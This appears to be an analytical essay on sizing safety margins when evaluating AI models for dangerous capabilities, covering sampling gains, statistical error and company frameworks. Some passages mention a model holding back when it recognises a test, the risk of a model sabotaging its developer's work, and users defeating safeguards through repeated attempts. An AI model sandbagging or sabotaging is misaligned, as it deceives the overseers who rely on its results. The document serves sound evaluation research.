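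Legal rules have mostly concerned training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and a since-revoked US executive order place no obligations on the compute a model uses when answering. Ord points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does require developers to take this compute into account. He suggests that regulators could rely more on capability tests that assume a large budget for each task.

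STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could follow it and still draw just one answer per question. Readers would at least know that the score leaves out any gain from repeated sampling.

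## How large should the safety margin be?

An evaluator who knows a model's score, and how much repeated sampling adds to it, still has to decide how far below the capability threshold the result must fall. One way is to add up everything the score may have missed:

score + sampling gain + statistical error + allowance for untested methods

If the total is below the threshold, the evaluator can rule out the ability as far as this test is concerned. The last three terms make up the safety margin.

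### Which parts can an evaluator measure?

An evaluator can measure the sampling gain directly by calculating voting scores from stored answers and by running self-judging and answer aggregation. The gains from different methods don't add up, because the user ends up with one answer. If voting adds 4 points and self-judging adds 3, the sampling gain is 4, unless a test of the two methods combined shows more. Picking the largest of several noisy measurements tends to overstate the gain a little, which is the safer mistake here.

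A test has a limited number of questions, so another set of equally hard questions would give a somewhat different score. A standard formula gives the likely size of this statistical error.

The allowance for untested methods is a judgement. It has to cover techniques the evaluator had no time to try and techniques someone may invent while the model is still in use. Past results give a rough idea of the scale. For example, voting added 1 to 8 points to the scores of the open reasoning models that Komiyama and colleagues ran on graduate-level science questions. The allowance should grow with the time until the next test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a version the company has since replaced, called for informal forecasts of how much widely available techniques would improve before the next full round of testing. It also left headroom in case someone stole the model and improved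 it in the following months, though Anthropic admitted that such effects were very difficult to estimate.

Evaluators can easily count the sampling gain twice. Suppose a model scores 57% with greedy decoding and has a voting limit of 61% on a test with 1,000 questions, and the capability threshold is 65%. Allowing for statistical error adds about 2.5 points to the voting limit, for a total of 63.5%, and the model passes if the evaluator makes no further allowance. If the evaluator also adds the 4-point voting gain, which the 61% already includes, the total rises to 67.5% and the model fails.

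Double counting can be harder to notice with a product's parallel setting, whose score already includes some benefit from multiple lines of reasoning. The evaluator should measure how much voting adds to that setting instead of using the gain measured on the ordinary model. Similarly, if the score already counts every refused question as correct, the evaluator should leave those questions out when measuring the sampling gain.

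### A worked decision

Now suppose the test has only 200 questions, with the same scores and the same threshold. For a score s on n questions, each marked right or wrong, the one-sided 95% upper bound is approximately

s + 1.645 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

If the evaluator repeated the whole procedure with many different sets of questions, this bound would fall below the true score about 5% of the time.

| | Greedy score | Voting limit |
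|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 200 | 114 | 122 |
| Score | 57% | 61% |
| Statistical error | 5.8 points | 5.7 points |
| Upper bound | About 63% | About 67% |
| Below the 65% threshold? | Yes | No |

The model passes on its greedy score but fails once the evaluator allows for voting. A difference of eight questions is enough to change the result, even before the evaluator adds any allowance for untested methods.

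The calculation treats the voting limit as exact, but near-ties make it uncertain. If the correct answer leads only narrowly on 6 of the 122 questions counted as correct, and trails narrowly on another 6, the limit could be anywhere from 58% to 64%. Using 64% raises the upper bound to almost 70%.

More samples would settle some of the close questions, but only more questions would reduce the statistical error. With a voting limit of 61%, the evaluator would need just over 400 questions to bring the upper bound below 65%. About 104 would be enough for the greedy score, because it is twice as far from the threshold. Some expert-written biology tests have even fewer questions, such as OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test, which has 60.

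### What do the companies' rules require?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company's tests for dangerous capabilities should approximate everything an adversary could get out of the model. It calls for evaluators to use the highest-capability settings, the best available software around the model, and a version that almost never refuses. Even then, OpenAI treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound, because techniques keep improving.

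Read literally, the rule about settings covers the Pro versions, which OpenAI has only sometimes tested separately. The rule doesn't specify how many answers an evaluator should draw. Before testing, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level, but the final decision rests on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The framework contains no numerical margin between a score and a threshold.

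A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, commits the company to "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but gives no number either. As an example of a margin, it says OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when the company could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had reached it.

OpenAI wrote this document partly to comply with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. As Ord pointed out, the code requires developers to take account of the compute a model uses when answering. The AI safety nonprofit METR (2025) has published a template for company frameworks, based mainly on the code's safety and security chapter. METR warns that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels, so a developer could fill in every section and still have too small a margin.

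Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets neither a numerical safety margin nor a rule on how many samples to draw. Anthropic now relies more on arguments than on scores. It says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and it recommends that developers instead make a "strong argument" about the risk that remains after safeguards. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, the argument should show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

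### Why did Anthropic abandon its numerical buffer?

Anthropic once used a numerical margin. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, aimed for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power spent on training with improvements in algorithms. The tests were meant to flag a model well before it became dangerous, and Anthropic planned to repeat them after every fourfold increase in effective compute. A model that narrowly avoided being flagged could therefore go through a fourfold increase before its next test and still be short of the danger level.

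The 2023 policy also allowed for weak elicitation. A model counted as dangerous if it could reach the danger level with further techniques, such as better prompting or extra training, that cost less than 1% of its original training. Repeated sampling fitted easily within this limit. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the limit would be $1 million, enough for 10 million samples at 10 cents each.

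The buffer was measured in effective compute, so an evaluator would have had to convert it into points to compare it with a test score. Suppose every doubling of effective compute raises a model's score by 3 points. A sixfold buffer is then worth about 8 points. If the evaluator overlooks a voting gain of 4 points, that gain uses up about half of those points, and the rest cover only about a 2.4-fold increase in effective compute. The model could then cross the threshold before its next scheduled test.

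Anthropic had trouble following its own rule. In an October 2024 review in the policy's update log, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N (drawing several answers and keeping the best), and that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The company considered the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models low, and said it had begun to track such gaps.

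That month, Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer and the 1% rule with more general requirements. Evaluators had to match the effort they expected from adversaries and estimate informally how further progress would affect the results. Anthropic said that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be, and that specific methods could become outdated.

This is a good argument against using one permanent number for every model and test, but a weaker one against publishing a number for a particular test. In the worked example, an evaluator can state that voting adds 4 points and statistical error adds 5.7, then give a separate figure for the allowance and explain it. Readers who disagree with the allowance can substitute their own.

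### Do company reports show why a score implies safety?

Critics of company evaluations object that a report may give a score and declare the model safe without showing how the score supports that conclusion. In the worked example, a reader would want to know why the model becomes dangerous at 65%, because a larger margin cannot help if the threshold is wrong.

OpenAI's High threshold in biology, for example, concerns meaningful help for novices, but several of the reference scores on its tests come from experts. A model that scores below an expert may still know far more than a novice. A score above the experts' is ambiguous too, as Ho and Berg noted. Evaluators need to accompany the score with an argument about what a person could do with the answers.

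Some of the vagueness is in the companies' rules. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and says it is very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need from its safeguards against misuse. An evaluator cannot say how far a model is from a threshold if readers would disagree about where that threshold is.

The companies accept part of this criticism. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and reasoning for each major release, though it may redact or summarise them for security or commercial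 reasons.

There is a reasonable case for holistic judgement, since no single test captures everything that matters. An expert who watches a model fail at a crucial laboratory step may learn more than from a multiple-choice score. But outsiders can check that judgement only if the developer explains which evidence changed its assessment and what result would have led to the opposite decision.

One possible answer is a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe. Industries such as aviation already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". Its early guidelines concern training runs, however, so they do not yet settle how a developer should justify a conclusion from a biology or chemistry score.

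### Can a margin be too large?

An evaluator who assumes the worst at every step may find that no useful model passes. In the 200-question example, they might add 4 points for voting, 3 for close questions, 6 for statistical error and 5 for future methods, for a total margin of 18 points. Any model that scores 47% or more would then fail a 65% threshold. The test would no longer separate very different models, and developers would apply the same safeguards to all of them, which would hinder legitimate researchers. Anthropic raised a similar concern when it dropped its numerical buffer, noting that predefined tests can be overly conservative compared with the actual danger level.

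Part of the problem is arithmetic. Independent errors rarely all take their worst values at once, so adding their upper bounds exaggerates the total. Suppose the evaluator measures the greedy score on the 200 questions but estimates the voting gain on a separate set of 50. The error is 5.8 points for the score and, if the gain varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, about 7 points for the gain. Adding both errors to 61% gives about 74%. The correct way to combine independent errors is to take the square root of the sum of their squares:

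√(5.8² + 7.0²) ≈ 9 points

This gives an upper bound of about 70%. The model still fails, but by 5 points instead of 9.

The shortcut does not work for errors with a common cause. If the model recognises that it is being tested and holds back, its greedy score and its voting score may both be too low. Adding more questions would not reveal the problem, so the evaluator would have to allow for it separately.

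The size of the margin should also depend on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let C be the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and L the loss from leaving them out when the model is in fact dangerous. If P is the probability that the model is over the threshold, safeguards are worthwhile when

P > C / (C + L)

If the loss is 19 times the cost, the developer should act once P exceeds 5%, which roughly corresponds to the 95% bound in the worked example. If the loss is 99 times the cost, the threshold falls to 1%. Nobody knows the ratio precisely for a biological attack, but writing down estimates at least makes disagreements about it visible.

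The formula also shows why a graded response helps. Suppose a lighter measure, such as closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, costs a tenth as much as the full safeguards and prevents half of the loss. If L is 19 times C, the lighter measure is worth introducing once P exceeds about 1%. The developer can then use a wide margin for the lighter measure and a narrower one for the full safeguards. For the 200-question test, if the measured score is the centre of a normal distribution, the decisions would be as follows.

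| Voting limit | Chance that the true value is at least 65% | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2% | No added safeguards |
| 59% | 4% | Light measure |
| 61% | 12% | Full safeguards |

These probabilities cover only statistical error, so a real decision would also need an allowance for untested methods. But a mistake of a few points would now usually change the model's safeguards by one step, rather than from none to all of them.

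Anthropic has used or suggested similar steps. Under its 2025 policy, if a model was barely below a threshold, the company could limit further training until stronger safeguards were ready. Its 2026 policy suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research could trigger less demanding measures. The critical post about OpenAI's framework gives another reason to accept some error, which is that small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse, while the company can still withdraw the model. Open models need a larger margin because their developers can't withdraw them after release.

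### When a developer cannot rule the danger out

Another response to uncertainty is precautionary classification, in which a developer treats a model as over the threshold because it cannot show that the model is below it. Anthropic made this a rule in its 2025 policy and turned on stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 on this basis. The company expected there might be long periods when a model was not demonstrably close to a threshold but the evidence was too weak to rule out the risk.

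OpenAI took a similar approach to cybersecurity in 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level, the higher of the framework's two thresholds. OpenAI tightened security before making a final decision, and paused work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September, after further tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

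In this case, waiting for proof would have delayed the stricter controls by about three weeks. But one correct call does not show how often such precautions will prove unnecessary, and they can hold up a developer's work. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that many Astra-related and cyber-related research projects remained paused later in August, although OpenAI was also responding to a security breach by another of its models. Precautionary classification is easiest to defend when the developer already has the safeguards and can apply them without stopping its work.

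Once a developer treats a model as over a threshold, the size of the margin below that threshold matters much less. The developer will apply the same safeguards whether the voting limit is 61% or 67%. Under its framework, OpenAI concentrates testing on models that might reach a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report covers, and it expects to reuse many safeguards from one release to the next. This is why GPT-5.5 Pro could overtake the experts on the tacit-knowledge test without any practical consequence.

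The more important uncertainty is then whether the safeguards work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes checking at each stage whether the company's combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and the access people have to it. Repeated sampling can also help users get past safeguards. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past a safeguard, a user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A safeguard that bans the user after a few blocked attempts would be much harder to defeat this way.

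The developer still needs a margin below the next threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a follow-up assessment for this purpose whenever the company upgraded a model's safeguards. A model that can clearly help novices make a known biological weapon may or may not be able to help experts design a new one. To rule out the second ability, the evaluator has to measure the sampling gain again on harder tests, because a gain of 4 points on questions for novices is weak evidence of the gain on expert tasks.
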